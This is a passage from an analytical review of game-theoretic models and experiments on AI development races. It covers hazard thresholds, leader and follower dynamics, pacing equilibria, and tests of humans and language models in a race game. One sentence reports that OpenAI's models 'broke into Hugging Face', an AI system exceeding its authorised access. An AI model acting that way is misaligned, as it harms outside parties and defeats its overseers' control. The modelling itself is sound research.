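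The result depends mostly on the assumption about the rival, as Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence shows. A country that doesn't strike first can expect to stay at peace, so the worse a nuclear war would be, the more the country would need to gain from a first strike to justify it. Tan's formula for a first strike is the same as the one for deploying AGI when the alternative is that nobody deploys it. The nuclear and AGI cases differ only in what happens to a player that waits.

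The cancellation effect is therefore compatible with RAND's finding that a large enough danger turns the race into a stag hunt. In RAND's formulas, the danger also cancels out of T − S, the comparison Tan makes, and out of P − S. It remains in T − R because two firms that both hold back avoid the added danger. Tan acknowledges the difference and describes a race already under way, in which the opponent accelerates by default. The severity of a disaster may not affect a firm's decision at all if it is sure its rival won't wait, but it can matter a great deal when both firms might still agree to wait.

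Tan also predicts that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would do little to slow the race unless it changed the payoffs. The one recent case suggests otherwise, since OpenAI slowed down the month after its models broke into Hugging Face. But that incident was largely OpenAI's own problem, so the loss didn't cancel out as one shared by both firms would.

### How much danger a month of delay must remove

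These models show why firms might race, but not how much faster they would go than if they acted together. Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates that difference. In its model, each of N labs decides what share of its computing power to use for capability research. The race begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake. If no catastrophe occurs, one lab wins a commercial prize, and labs that finish earlier are more likely to win it.

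Three more numbers describe what a lab gains from speed:

- r is the discount rate per month.
- κ (kappa) is the contest sensitivity, roughly the proportion by which a month's head start raises a lab's odds against a rival.
- π (pi) is the prize's share of everything at stake. The labs keep the rest in equal parts, whoever wins.

Now let one of several level labs take an extra month. It receives its payoff a month later, which costs it a fraction r. Its chance of winning falls, which costs it another κ(N − 1)π/N. In return, the month makes a catastrophe less likely. Let v be the hazard saved when every lab takes the extra month. Each lab creates 1/N of the hazard, so one lab's delay saves only v/N. The lab accepts the delay if v/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N, or, after multiplying by N, if

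v ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Under a common rule, all the labs take the extra month together. They save the whole of v, nobody's odds change, and the only cost is the later payoff. They accept the delay if

v ≥ r.

In Gan's main example there are three labs, r is 0.25% a month, κ is 0.075 and π is one half. A year's head start then multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it removes a hazard of at least 8.3%, about 30 times the 0.25% required under a common rule. If the risk of catastrophe is 75%, removing a hazard of 8.3% lowers it to about 73%.

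| | Hazard a month must save | Computing power spent on research | Length of the race | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, each counting all the hazard it creates | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Three labs, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
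| A common rule for three labs | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures describe a scenario whose 18 months and 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on research and chose κ to produce that result. The row for three racing labs therefore restates the assumptions, and only the other rows are results. The common rule is also extreme, since a lab that spends 0.06% of its computing power on research has nearly stopped doing research. If the rule could delay the end of the race by no more than a year, the risk would still be 47%.

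Delay helps in this model only because safety research continues in the meantime. A slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level, exposed to the remaining danger. If safety research produced nothing, delay would increase the danger, and even labs under a common rule would not slow down.

The labs race because they compete for the prize and because each ignores the part of its hazard that falls on the others. The share of the danger due to each cause depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the contest for the prize first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the labs already count all the hazard they create, the risk is 33%, and removing the contest closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65%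 of the gap.

The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A month's head start in the contest is worth 2.5% of a lab's payoff, so a lab that counts all of its hazard will give up that head start to avoid a hazard of 2.5%. A lab that counts only a third of its hazard will give it up only to avoid three times as much, or 7.5%.

The contest matters less when the technology is less dangerous. Gan also sets the risk from a full-speed race at 25%. In that case, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap and removing it second closes 20%, for an average of 44%. Below a risk of about 12%, discounting and uncounted hazard alone would make labs spend more than half their computing power on research. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%. These estimates aren't directly comparable because they aren't limited to a full-speed race, but at that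 level of risk the labs would race even if they gained nothing extra by being first.

Gan finds that a voluntary pledge to go at the common pace, as distinct from a common rule, would not hold.

### Two firms or more

A third firm makes a disaster more likely in some models but not in others. It does so in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, where the firms share a fixed pool of resources, and in Gan's, where each new lab brings its own computing power. With two labs in Gan's model, a month of delay must avert a hazard of 5.0% to be worthwhile. That threshold rises to 8.3% with three labs and 10.6% with four. Four labs would use every chip they could for research, and the risk of disaster would reach 81%.

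In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams can reduce the danger only when each team knows its own capability but not the others'. With enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five then raises the risk from 8% to 17% when μ, the range of capability, is 3, but lowers it from 3% to about 1% when μ is 5. Under these conditions only weak teams cut safety, and when capability varies widely, the best of five teams is seldom weak.

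Polborn reached the opposite conclusion a year before the paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. As long as players value winning no more than they fear the catastrophe, the risk is highest with two competitors. A catastrophe is just as bad for each player however many others it kills, but with more rivals, loosening restrictions slightly is less likely to win the contest. In the example where two players face a 7% risk, five players face a risk of about 4.5%.

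The difference comes mainly from how the danger adds up. In Polborn's game, a player who goes further than the rest raises the whole risk, so it faces the full danger however many rivals it has. In Gan's main example, the industry's total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs, so with each extra lab, every lab creates a smaller share of the hazard and takes only that share into account. Gan also tries a version in which every lab adds a fixed amount of hazard. Competitive pressure then peaks at three labs, but the total risk rises with each lab from one to five, because each is another place where a catastrophe could start.

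## Being ahead, behind or level

In most of the games so far, the two firms start level. Real firms are often weeks or months apart, and the gap affects what each gains by racing.

Suppose Firm A's best model has 10 units of capability and Firm B's has 8. If Firm B reaches 10 while Firm A is still there, it has caught up. If Firm B reaches 11 first, it has overtaken Firm A, or "leapfrogged" it. Firm A pre-empts Firm B if it uses its head start to make competing unprofitable for Firm B, for example by winning most of the customers before Firm B has anything to sell.

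### Why a small lead can end a race

In 1983, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues asked in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* when a firm with a tiny head start can drive its rival out. In their first example, two firms look for the same patentable discovery, and one starts slightly earlier. Each pays a steady cost for research, and its chance of success grows with experience. The patent is valuable enough to cover the cost of one firm's search but not both.

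If both firms carry on, the leader is the first to gain enough experience to expect a profit even with its rival still in the race. From then on the leader will never quit, so the follower, which still expects a loss at that point, has to drop out. Both firms can work this out at the start, so the follower drops out at once, even if its chance of making the discovery first is almost as good as the leader's.

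This reasoning fails if the follower can leapfrog the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. If research comes in stages, a less experienced firm may get lucky, complete the first stage before its rival and become the favourite. Or, if each firm learns only later how hard the other has been working, a follower can work harder and draw level before the leader reacts.

An example with illustrative numbers shows the effect of the delay. A patent is worth 20. In each period a firm can quit, take one research step at a cost of 1, or take two steps at a cost of 4, and it sees its rival's choice only afterwards. The leader needs one more step to finish. If both firms finish in the same period, the one with more steps in total wins, and a coin toss settles a tie.

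| Follower's position | Leader's choice | Follower's choice | Average steps by both firms together | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Two steps | Two steps | 4 | 6 each |
| One step behind | One step (40%) or two (60%) | Quits (70%) or takes two steps (30%) | 2.2 | Leader 16, follower 0 |
| Two steps behind | One step | Quits | 1 | Leader 19, follower 0 |

The firms in the middle row have to be unpredictable. If the follower were certain to quit, the leader would save money by taking only one step, and the follower could then take two and tie. If the leader were certain to take two steps, the follower would quit, making the leader's second step unnecessary.

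Two level firms do four times as much research as a leader whose rival has quit, for the same patent. The sooner firms see each other's effort, the smaller the lead that makes a follower give up. The prediction about level firms has some laboratory support. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, paired people at random in a patent race and varied who started ahead. The average player put in the most effort when level with their opponent.

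An AI firm that falls behind has much less reason to quit than the follower in the patent race. That follower gives up because two firms can't both make a profit, but the second most popular AI assistant has hundreds of millions of users. A patent race also ends with one discovery, whereas an AI firm that loses one round can try to win the next.

### Can a leader afford to be careful?

A leader whose rival has quit can slow down to the pace that minimizes its costs. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, the stronger team takes more precautions the further ahead it is. Anthropic relies on the same idea in its February 2026 policy, where it promises to delay a dangerous model only while the company has a significant lead.

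The patent model only partly supports this. The leader slows down because moving fast is expensive, but the model includes no safety work, so it doesn't show that a leader would spend the extra time on tests instead of just keeping the savings.

A lead also runs out if the leader keeps delaying its models to test them. Suppose Firm A is three months ahead and gives each new model one month of testing that Firm B skips. After three models the firms are level. Firm A can then keep testing without falling behind only if Firm B starts testing too, or if something else restores the lead, such as AI that speeds up Firm A's own research. A three-month lead is long enough for one thorough round of tests, but it can't offset a permanently slower pace.

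Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that leads in AI are short. First place on OpenRouter changed hands at least twice in 2025. Zhang and colleagues found that a flagship model soon has comparable rivals and loses much of its revenue share within months.

The best-selling model isn't always the most capable, but in November 2024 users also had only a slight preference for the best model over the fourth-placed firm's. If leads still last only weeks or a few months, they are far shorter than the extra year or two Amodei wants for alignment.

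### When the firm behind gambles

A follower that doesn't quit may take more risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states, each of which can deploy a dangerous technology before it has learned how to reduce the risk. A disaster would harm both. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower isn't very capable, the follower doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the follower is closer to the leader, it cuts corners on safety, and the danger to both falls if it catches up.

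Illustrative numbers again make the reasons easier to see. Suppose a disaster lowers a firm's payoff by 100, and losing the race lowers it by an amount that varies. The firm can wait or rush, and rushing always carries a 10% risk of disaster.

- **Far behind**, it has a 5% chance of winning if it waits and 10% if it rushes.
- **Slightly behind**, it has a 10% chance if it waits and 40% if it rushes.
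- **Level**, it has a 50% chance if it waits and 65% if it rushes. It also understands the technology well enough to release a tamer version, which wins 60% of the time with a 2% risk of disaster.

| Cost of losing | Far behind | Slightly behind | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| 20 | Waits | Waits | Releases the tamer version |
| 40 | Waits | Rushes | Releases the tamer version |

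In the last row, a firm slightly behind expects to lose 36 if it waits (90% of 40) and 30 if it rushes (10 from the risk of disaster plus 50% of 40). Catching up lowers the risk it takes from 10% to 2% in this row, but raises it from zero to 2% in the middle row. A firm far behind never rushes in this example, because it would probably lose anyway.

If a firm cares only about profit and a disaster would end all profits, the cost of losing depends on how much second place pays. If second place pays 60% as much as first, losing costs 40 on this scale, and a firm slightly behind would rush. If it pays 80% as much, losing costs 20, and the firm would wait. Firms that are behind are therefore less dangerous in a market that rewards the runner-up well.

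The same example shows how safety research can backfire, an effect Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation. Suppose that losing the race has a payoff of −20 and that researchers cut the risk from rushing from 10% to 7%. A firm slightly behind now has an expected payoff of −17.6 if it rushes and −18 if it waits, so it rushes. The technology has become safer, but the risk this firm takes has risen from zero to 7%. A larger improvement would reduce the danger again.

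A leader that expects its rival to gamble may also hurry, to keep the rival's more dangerous technology from being used. A desperate firm that is behind can therefore make both firms less careful.

This seems to contradict *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, in which rivals that discover they are close cut safety drastically. The two models differ in what a firm gains by catching up. In the example above, a firm that draws level has also learned how to release something safer. A firm that catches up by distilling its rival's model may gain the capability without that understanding, and could be as reckless as before.

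### People in a race for money

In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which tests how people behave when they are ahead or behind. They recruited people online and paired them at random. Each participant played a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round.

A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. If both chose safe, each earned 1.0 that round, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2.0. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100, worth £2, and if the players were level, they shared it.

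Speed came with a risk of losing everything earned in the race. Only a winner or tied player faced this risk, which rose with how often they had chosen unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner who chose unsafe in half of the rounds had a 30% risk if the maximum was 60%. Players could see each other's past choices, progress and risk.

Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before they collected the data, and neither came true. They expected more safe choices when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected players' general taste for risk to predict their behaviour in the race, but the measure they used, which of six gambles each player picked, did not predict it.

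They then added the 10% group, which chose unsafe 64% of the time. They ran the groups at different times and drew them from different populations, which weakens the comparison. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. The effect of the maximum risk is no longer statistically significant after accounting for nationality and other personal differences.

The more interesting results are patterns that had not been predicted. They come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern is that players tended to choose unsafe after their opponent had done so. The coefficient is about 0.6, so an opponent's unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8. For a player who had just chosen safe and was otherwise equally likely to choose either, this raises the chance of choosing unsafe from 50% to about 65%.

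Some of this may not be a reaction to the opponent's last move. In a second analysis that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race, the coefficient falls to 0.28 and is just short of statistical significance.

The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen safe in a round, each step a player was behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of an unsafe choice, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. This result is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice.

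After a round in which both players had chosen unsafe, the coefficients point slightly in the opposite direction, with players who were ahead more likely to choose unsafe again. Players who were ahead were therefore more cautious only when neither player had just chosen unsafe. This modestly supports the idea that leaders have room to be safe, but it does not suggest that a leader already in a race will slow down.

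### What the theory predicted

To compare these choices with theory, suppose that each player picks safe or unsafe once and sticks with it for nine rounds. Two safe players share the prize and each earn 1.0 a round, so R = 50 + 9 = 59. A safe player whose opponent races earns 0.6 a round, so S = 5.4. Without the risk of a setback, a player who races alone would earn 100 + 21.6 = 121.6, and two who race would earn 50 + 18 = 68 each. Multiplying these two amounts by the chance of avoiding a setback gives T and P.

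| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Trust in the opponent needed to choose safe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | No amount is enough | 64% |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 3% | 56% |

T falls below R at a maximum risk of 0.515, and P falls below S at 0.921. Racing is dominant below 0.515, the game is a stag hunt between the two values, and restraint is dominant above 0.921.

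Players' behaviour changed far less than these payoffs did. Between the 10% and 60% groups, the game changes from one with a dominant choice to a stag hunt, yet unsafe choices fell by only eight percentage points. At 90% the game is still a stag hunt, but safe is the better choice if the opponent is more than 3% likely to choose it too, compared with 68% in the 60% group. Players at 90% were still no more careful than those at 60%.

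The two switching points are for races in which nobody changes course. A player who can change course does better against someone who always chooses safe by choosing unsafe once and safe from then on, which wins by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, the winner faces a risk of 10% and expects to earn 99, compared with 59 for always choosing safe. Because even the smallest lead wins the whole prize, it is never an equilibrium for both players to always choose safe when they can change course.

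At 90%, the best of the four plans that Domingos and Han compare is to start safe and then copy the opponent. Against an opponent who always races, the copier finishes half a step behind but earns 16.6, while the winner's expected payoff is only 11.8, because only winners risk a setback. An AI firm could not count on this advantage, since a careless firm can cause an accident whether or not it is ahead.

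Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which players tend to copy whoever earns more. With strong copying, 99% of choices are unsafe when the maximum risk is 10%, 98% when it is 60% and 2% when it is 90%. Real players showed no drop like this. A version with much more random behaviour comes closer, but the researchers chose its settings to fit the data.

### Language models in the same race

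The August 2026 study *Humans Are More Diverse* gave the same game to seven language models and compared their first five rounds with those of 340 people.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano matches people on average, but players behaved in very different ways that the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, which is closer to the theory than people's choices were. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe between 12% and 15% of the time at every level of risk. The researchers sorted all the races into eleven typical patterns of play and found all eleven among people but only two in Claude Opus 5's races.

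Being behind also affected some models more than others. In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option in 20% of its decisions when it was leading and 33% when it was last. Position made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano, which chose the unsafe option 84% of the time when leading and 87% when last.

The pattern reversed when the prompt described GPT-5-nano's company as run by someone with a strong taste for risk. The model then chose unsafe 63% of the time in the lead and 50% in last place. This is probably because unsafe choices move a player forward faster, so the players in front tend to be those who were already taking risks, and not because leading made the model reckless. The same effect complicates the human data, where winners chose unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

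Changing the personality described in the prompt from the most cautious of six to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own willingness to take risks, as measured by the gambles, made almost no difference to how they played.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game, because a sensible-looking series of choices doesn't prove understanding. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. It was not one of the seven models in the comparison, and stronger models may do better.

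### What this can tell us about firms

The human experiment shows that people will take a large private risk to stay in a race, even when the instructions label that choice unsafe. It is much weaker evidence of how often AI firms would do so. The prize was worth £2, the session took about 20 minutes, and the players could not talk to each other or build a reputation. At an AI firm, managers, lawyers and safety staff have months to argue about a decision and far more to lose.

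The game also has no shared disaster, because a setback cost the winner its own earnings and didn't affect the opponent. The experiment therefore can't show whether people slow down when their haste endangers both sides. Two players who both chose unsafe also earned more in each round than two who both chose safe, which may have made racing seem more normal than it would in a game where it hurts both players from the start.

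Results from isolated pairs may not carry over to a whole industry. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulated a related race among up to about a thousand developers, each competing with its neighbours in a network. When every developer had the same small number of neighbours, unsafe development was about as common as in a fully connected industry. It was much less common when a few developers had far more connections than the rest.

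The language models are poor substitutes for executives because a short description in the prompt can greatly change their choices. Their results are more useful as a warning about simulations. A researcher could make the same model look careful or reckless by describing the company's boss differently, and could mistake an average that matches people's for human-like behaviour.

The tendency to follow the opponent is the human result most likely to apply to firms. Earlier experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas also found that many people copy the other player's last move, so the result doesn't depend only on this game or on an unplanned analysis. Players were also more likely to switch from unsafe to safe when their opponent had just chosen safe.

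## When restraint lasts

In a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, a firm does better by racing, even if it would like both firms to hold back. But AI firms compete again with every new model, so racing now may leave a firm worse off later.

### The threat of an endless race

Suppose each firm holds back until either one races, and then races in every later round. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. When both firms use it, each earns R in every round. If one firm races anyway, it earns T in that round and P in every round after that.

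Whether cheating pays depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of $1 of profit in the next round. It reflects both the discount rate and the chance that there will be a next round. Restraint is worth R/(1 − δ) in total and cheating is worth T + δP/(1 − δ), so restraint holds if

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, δ must be at least 1/2 for restraint to last. If a round lasts a year and a firm discounts the future at 10% a year, δ is 0.91 and restraint is easy to sustain. If the firm also sees a 40% chance each year that the contest will end, perhaps because someone has built AGI, δ falls to 0.55, which is barely enough.

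The threat is believable because a firm whose rival is racing does better by racing too. Milder threats may not be enough. If the firms return to restraint after one round of racing, a firm that cheats gains 2 now and loses 2 in the next round, so it benefits from cheating at any δ below 1. Restraint lasts only if δ is at least 0.62 with two rounds of punishment, or at least 0.54 with three.

Even when the game is repeated, it is still an equilibrium for both firms to race in every round. If each expects the other to do so, both race, however patient they are. A firm choosing between the grim trigger and always racing is therefore in a stag hunt. At δ = 0.8, it earns 15 in total if both firms use the trigger and 9 if it races against a rival that uses the trigger. It earns 5 if both always race and 4 if it alone uses the trigger. By the rule for stag hunts, it should use the trigger if it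 believes there is more than a 14% chance that its rival will too. At δ = 0.6, that chance would have to be more than 50%.

### Why lock-in weakens the threat

The formula assumes that a firm that cheats loses its advantage as soon as its rival starts racing too. With lock-in, some of the customers it won while racing alone stay, and it keeps earning from them during the punishment.

If this lead raises the cheat's payoff during the punishment from 1 to 2 per round, 2 replaces P in the formula and the required δ rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The firm with a δ of 0.55 would now cheat. If the payoff rises to 3 or more, no amount of patience can sustain restraint, because the cheat earns at least as much during the punishment as it did under restraint and has the one-off gain as well.

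When a lead lasts, a firm also needs to trust its rival more before it chooses restraint. At δ = 0.8, if the lead brings the cheating firm's payoff to 2 per round, a firm must be 33% sure that its rival will show restraint, instead of 14%, even if the lead doesn't lower the rival's payoff.

Restraint should therefore be easier to sustain in markets where a lead is soon lost. Being first seems to help AI firms little in winning new business customers, so a firm that cheated to win them would soon face real competition again. Consumer habits last longer, so restraint should be harder to sustain in consumer markets. It could be harder still if an AI sped up its developer's own research, because the developer's lead might grow while its rival was punishing it for cheating.

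### Repeated games in the laboratory

Economists have tested the theory with repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which the game continues after each round with a fixed probability, which serves as δ. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016), Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and more than 157,000 choices. People cooperate more when cooperation can be an equilibrium, but often most of them still defect. Cooperation becomes common only when it is the better choice even for someone who seriously doubts that the other player will cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette had already found in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011) that it isn't enough for cooperation to be the better choice against a player who is equally likely to cooperate or defect.

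People respond more strongly to the chance of future rounds after they have practiced. The survey estimates from pooled data that raising the chance of another round from about 10% to about 90% increases first-round cooperation by only about 13 percentage points in the first repeated game people play, but by 61 points in their fifteenth. AI firms have had no practice games, so they may behave more like the beginners, although their managers have far longer to think.

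Talking also helps players cooperate. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against the language model GPT-5.2. The payoffs were T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0, and each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, so δ was 0.8, well above the 0.35 the formula requires. A player choosing between the grim trigger and always defecting does better with the grim trigger if the chance that the other player also uses it is above about 27%. Without conversation, people cooperated in 49% of rounds, even though the AI nearly always cooperated at the start. A single chat before the game raised this to 84%.

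In a separate group, people played each other and could chat before every round. Both players cooperated in 69% of rounds. That is encouraging for two firms whose leaders can talk, but the players were students with no investors to answer to, and competition law may limit what rival firms can discuss.

### A model of pacing

A repeated two-by-two game allows only full restraint or racing. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold rises at a speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. Pacing, the policy Amodei called for in September 2026, means advancing no faster than this threshold rises.

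At each moment a firm's profit is

exp(a × own capability − b × rival's capability),

where exp(x) is the number 2.718… raised to the power x, and a is larger than b. (The paper calls them α and β.) A firm's own progress makes its profit grow at a rate of a, and its rival's progress makes it shrink at a rate of b. When both race, both profits grow at a rate of a − b. Development itself costs nothing. As described earlier, both firms face the hazard of a shared disaster whenever the more capable one is above the threshold.

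One of the paper's examples has a = 2, b = 1, g = ½ and a discount rate, r, of 3. If one unit of time is ten years, racing adds 20% a year to a firm's profit, a racing rival takes away 10% a year, and firms discount the future at 30% a year. Safety advances half as fast as a racing firm.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. The racing strategy is to go at full speed whatever happens. The pacing strategy depends on where the firms are:

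- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- Firms that are level race while they are below the threshold and keep pace with it once they reach it. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race.
- A firm that is ahead does whatever pays it best, given that its rival is racing to catch up. Often this means waiting for the rival.

A leader that waits for the follower to catch up gives up a temporary advantage in return for permanent safety. The follower adds no danger until it overtakes the leader, and once the firms are level, it will hold back too. If the leader ran ahead instead, the follower would keep chasing it and the race would go on.

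Firms using this strategy don't need to remember who cheated. A firm that speeds up on its own becomes the leader, and its rival then races only because it is behind. The leader can end the race at any time by waiting.

### Three levels of danger

Let V_pace be a firm's discounted value if both firms pace forever from the threshold, and V_race its value if both race forever from there. For each dollar of current profit, and with a constant hazard,

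- V_pace = 1 / (r − g(a − b))
- V_race = 1 / (r − (a − b) + hazard).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if the hazard is at least (1 − g)(a − b), the growth in profit that the firms give up by slowing down together. A higher cutoff, (1 − g)a, is the growth a leader gives up by slowing down alone. If the hazard changes with the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give an endless race from the threshold the same value as the changing hazard does.

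Below the lower cutoff, racing is the only equilibrium. Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and above the upper cutoff, pacing is the only one.

In the example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0, or 5% and 10% a year. The fourth column of the next table shows what a leader earns if it is on the threshold with a one-year lead, paces until its rival catches up two years later, and then has to race because the rival never slowed down.

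| Hazard | V_race | V_pace | Leader slows down, rival races on | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (4% a year) | 0.417 | 0.400 | 0.379 | Racing |
| 0.9 (9% a year) | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.340 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 (12% a year) | 0.313 | 0.400 | 0.322 | Pacing |

Fudenberg and Koh work out the middle row. At a hazard of 9% a year, both firms would rather pace together than race each other. But if the rival will race regardless, the leader gets 0.340 by slowing down and 0.345 by racing on, because the two safe years don't make up for the lost lead. If the rival would pace after catching up, the leader would get 0.370 by slowing down. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks the probability of this is more than about 17%.

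If racing carries a 12% chance of disaster each year, slowing down is more profitable even against a rival committed to racing, so two firms can't be stuck in an endless race. At 4%, both firms race because it is more profitable, although the chance of a disaster within ten years is 33% and a disaster is eventually certain.

The lower cutoff is hard to reach if profits are growing quickly. OpenAI's revenue has been growing about threefold a year. If profit grew that fast while both firms raced, and pacing halved the growth rate, the firms would prefer to pace only if racing carried more than a 42% chance of disaster each year. This is a rough upper limit, because much of the growth comes from new customers rather than better models, and such fast growth can't last. But it suggests that firms that care only about profit would accept a high risk of disaster during a boom.

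Strategies that remember the past don't lower this cutoff. Fudenberg and Koh also study a grim trigger, under which both firms pace until one of them departs from the pace and then both race forever. As long as the hazard never exceeds the higher cutoff, this sustains permanent pacing exactly when each firm prefers joint pacing to a joint race. There is no separate minimum for patience, unlike in the two-by-two game. The rival responds at once, so a cheat never gets a round of T. (A detection lag brings the temptation back.)

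Cooperation between firms isn't always safe. For some values of the hazard and the discount rate, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which both firms earn more than they would by pacing. The firms take turns developing beyond the threshold, and each accepts the danger during the other's turn. Outsiders would also bear that danger but wouldn't share the profit.

### When it is too late to wait

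The pacing strategy requires two level firms that are already above the threshold to pause until safety catches up. During the pause, they earn no extra profit and are still in danger. At a constant hazard of 9% a year, the paper's formulas imply that they will pause only if safety takes less than about 15 months to catch up, and will otherwise race forever.

In the example, safety catches up during a pause as quickly as it falls behind during a race. So 15 months of racing beyond the threshold is enough to make both firms unwilling to stop. An agreement to slow down would therefore have to come early, before the firms had anything dangerous to cite as a reason for it.

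A leader's patience also has a limit. At the same hazard, a leader on the threshold will wait for a rival up to about three years behind, measured by how long the rival would need to reach the leader's present level. If the rival is further behind, the leader races. Leads in AI have recently lasted weeks or months, so this limit should seldom apply.

### Faster safety, greater danger and more patience

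Greater danger favours pacing because it lowers the value of racing without changing the value of pacing along the threshold. So if researchers cut the hazard of models above the threshold from 9% to 4% a year, firms that had been pacing safely would start to race, and their risk of disaster over ten years would rise from zero to 33%.

Faster safety progress makes a race less dangerous, because the firms get ahead of safety more slowly, but it also means they give up less by pacing. The second effect is at least as strong as the first if the hazard rises no faster than in proportion to the distance from the threshold. Suppose the hazard is proportional to this distance and the effective hazard is again 9% a year. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the effective hazard falls to about 4.5%, but the cutoffs fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%, so racing is no longer an equilibrium.

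Research that speeds up safety progress is therefore a better way to encourage restraint than research that only makes a given lead over safety less harmful. But faster progress won't always rule out a race, because when safety moves almost as fast as the firms, a race barely takes them past the threshold and so isn't very dangerous.

Patience matters only if the danger grows during the race. With a constant hazard, racing brings the same extra growth and risk every year, so the comparison is the same for patient and impatient firms. If the hazard grows, a patient firm gives more weight to the later, more dangerous years. In the same example, with g back at 0.5, lowering the discount rate from 30% to 20% a year raises the effective hazard from 9% to about 11% a year, which is above the higher cutoff, so the more patient firms would not race.

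### The value of being able to restart

In these models, a reversible pause can be stronger than an irreversible one, because a firm that can start again can also retaliate.

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, assumes that a firm that stops can never start again, that the danger comes only from developing new technology, and that existing models are safe. With the profits from the pacing example and a hazard that rises as technology advances, the two firms would earn the most in total by stopping when the hazard reached a − b, or 10% a year. Instead, they continue until it reaches a, or 20% a year. If one stopped earlier, the other would continue alone to that point, knowing that the first could never respond.

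This is an argument for pauses that keep a firm's staff and computing power ready, and against asking one firm to give up frontier development for good in the hope that its rival will follow.

### Conditional safety and a finishing line

The leader in the pacing model can wait because there is always more profit to earn later. It would be much less willing to let its rival catch up just before a finish line.

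Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *To regulate or not*, study a race with a finish line. Developers must complete a certain number of steps to reach "AI supremacy" in some field. They earn a little in each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Unsafe development is faster, but the developer may lose everything. Some developers are always safe and some are always unsafe. Others are conditionally safe. They start safe and then copy what their opponent did in the previous round. Over time, developers tend to imitate those who earn more.

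If the finish is near, conditional safety does not help. A conditionally safe firm falls behind an unsafe one in the first round. After that both go equally fast, so the gap never closes and the unsafe firm wins the prize.

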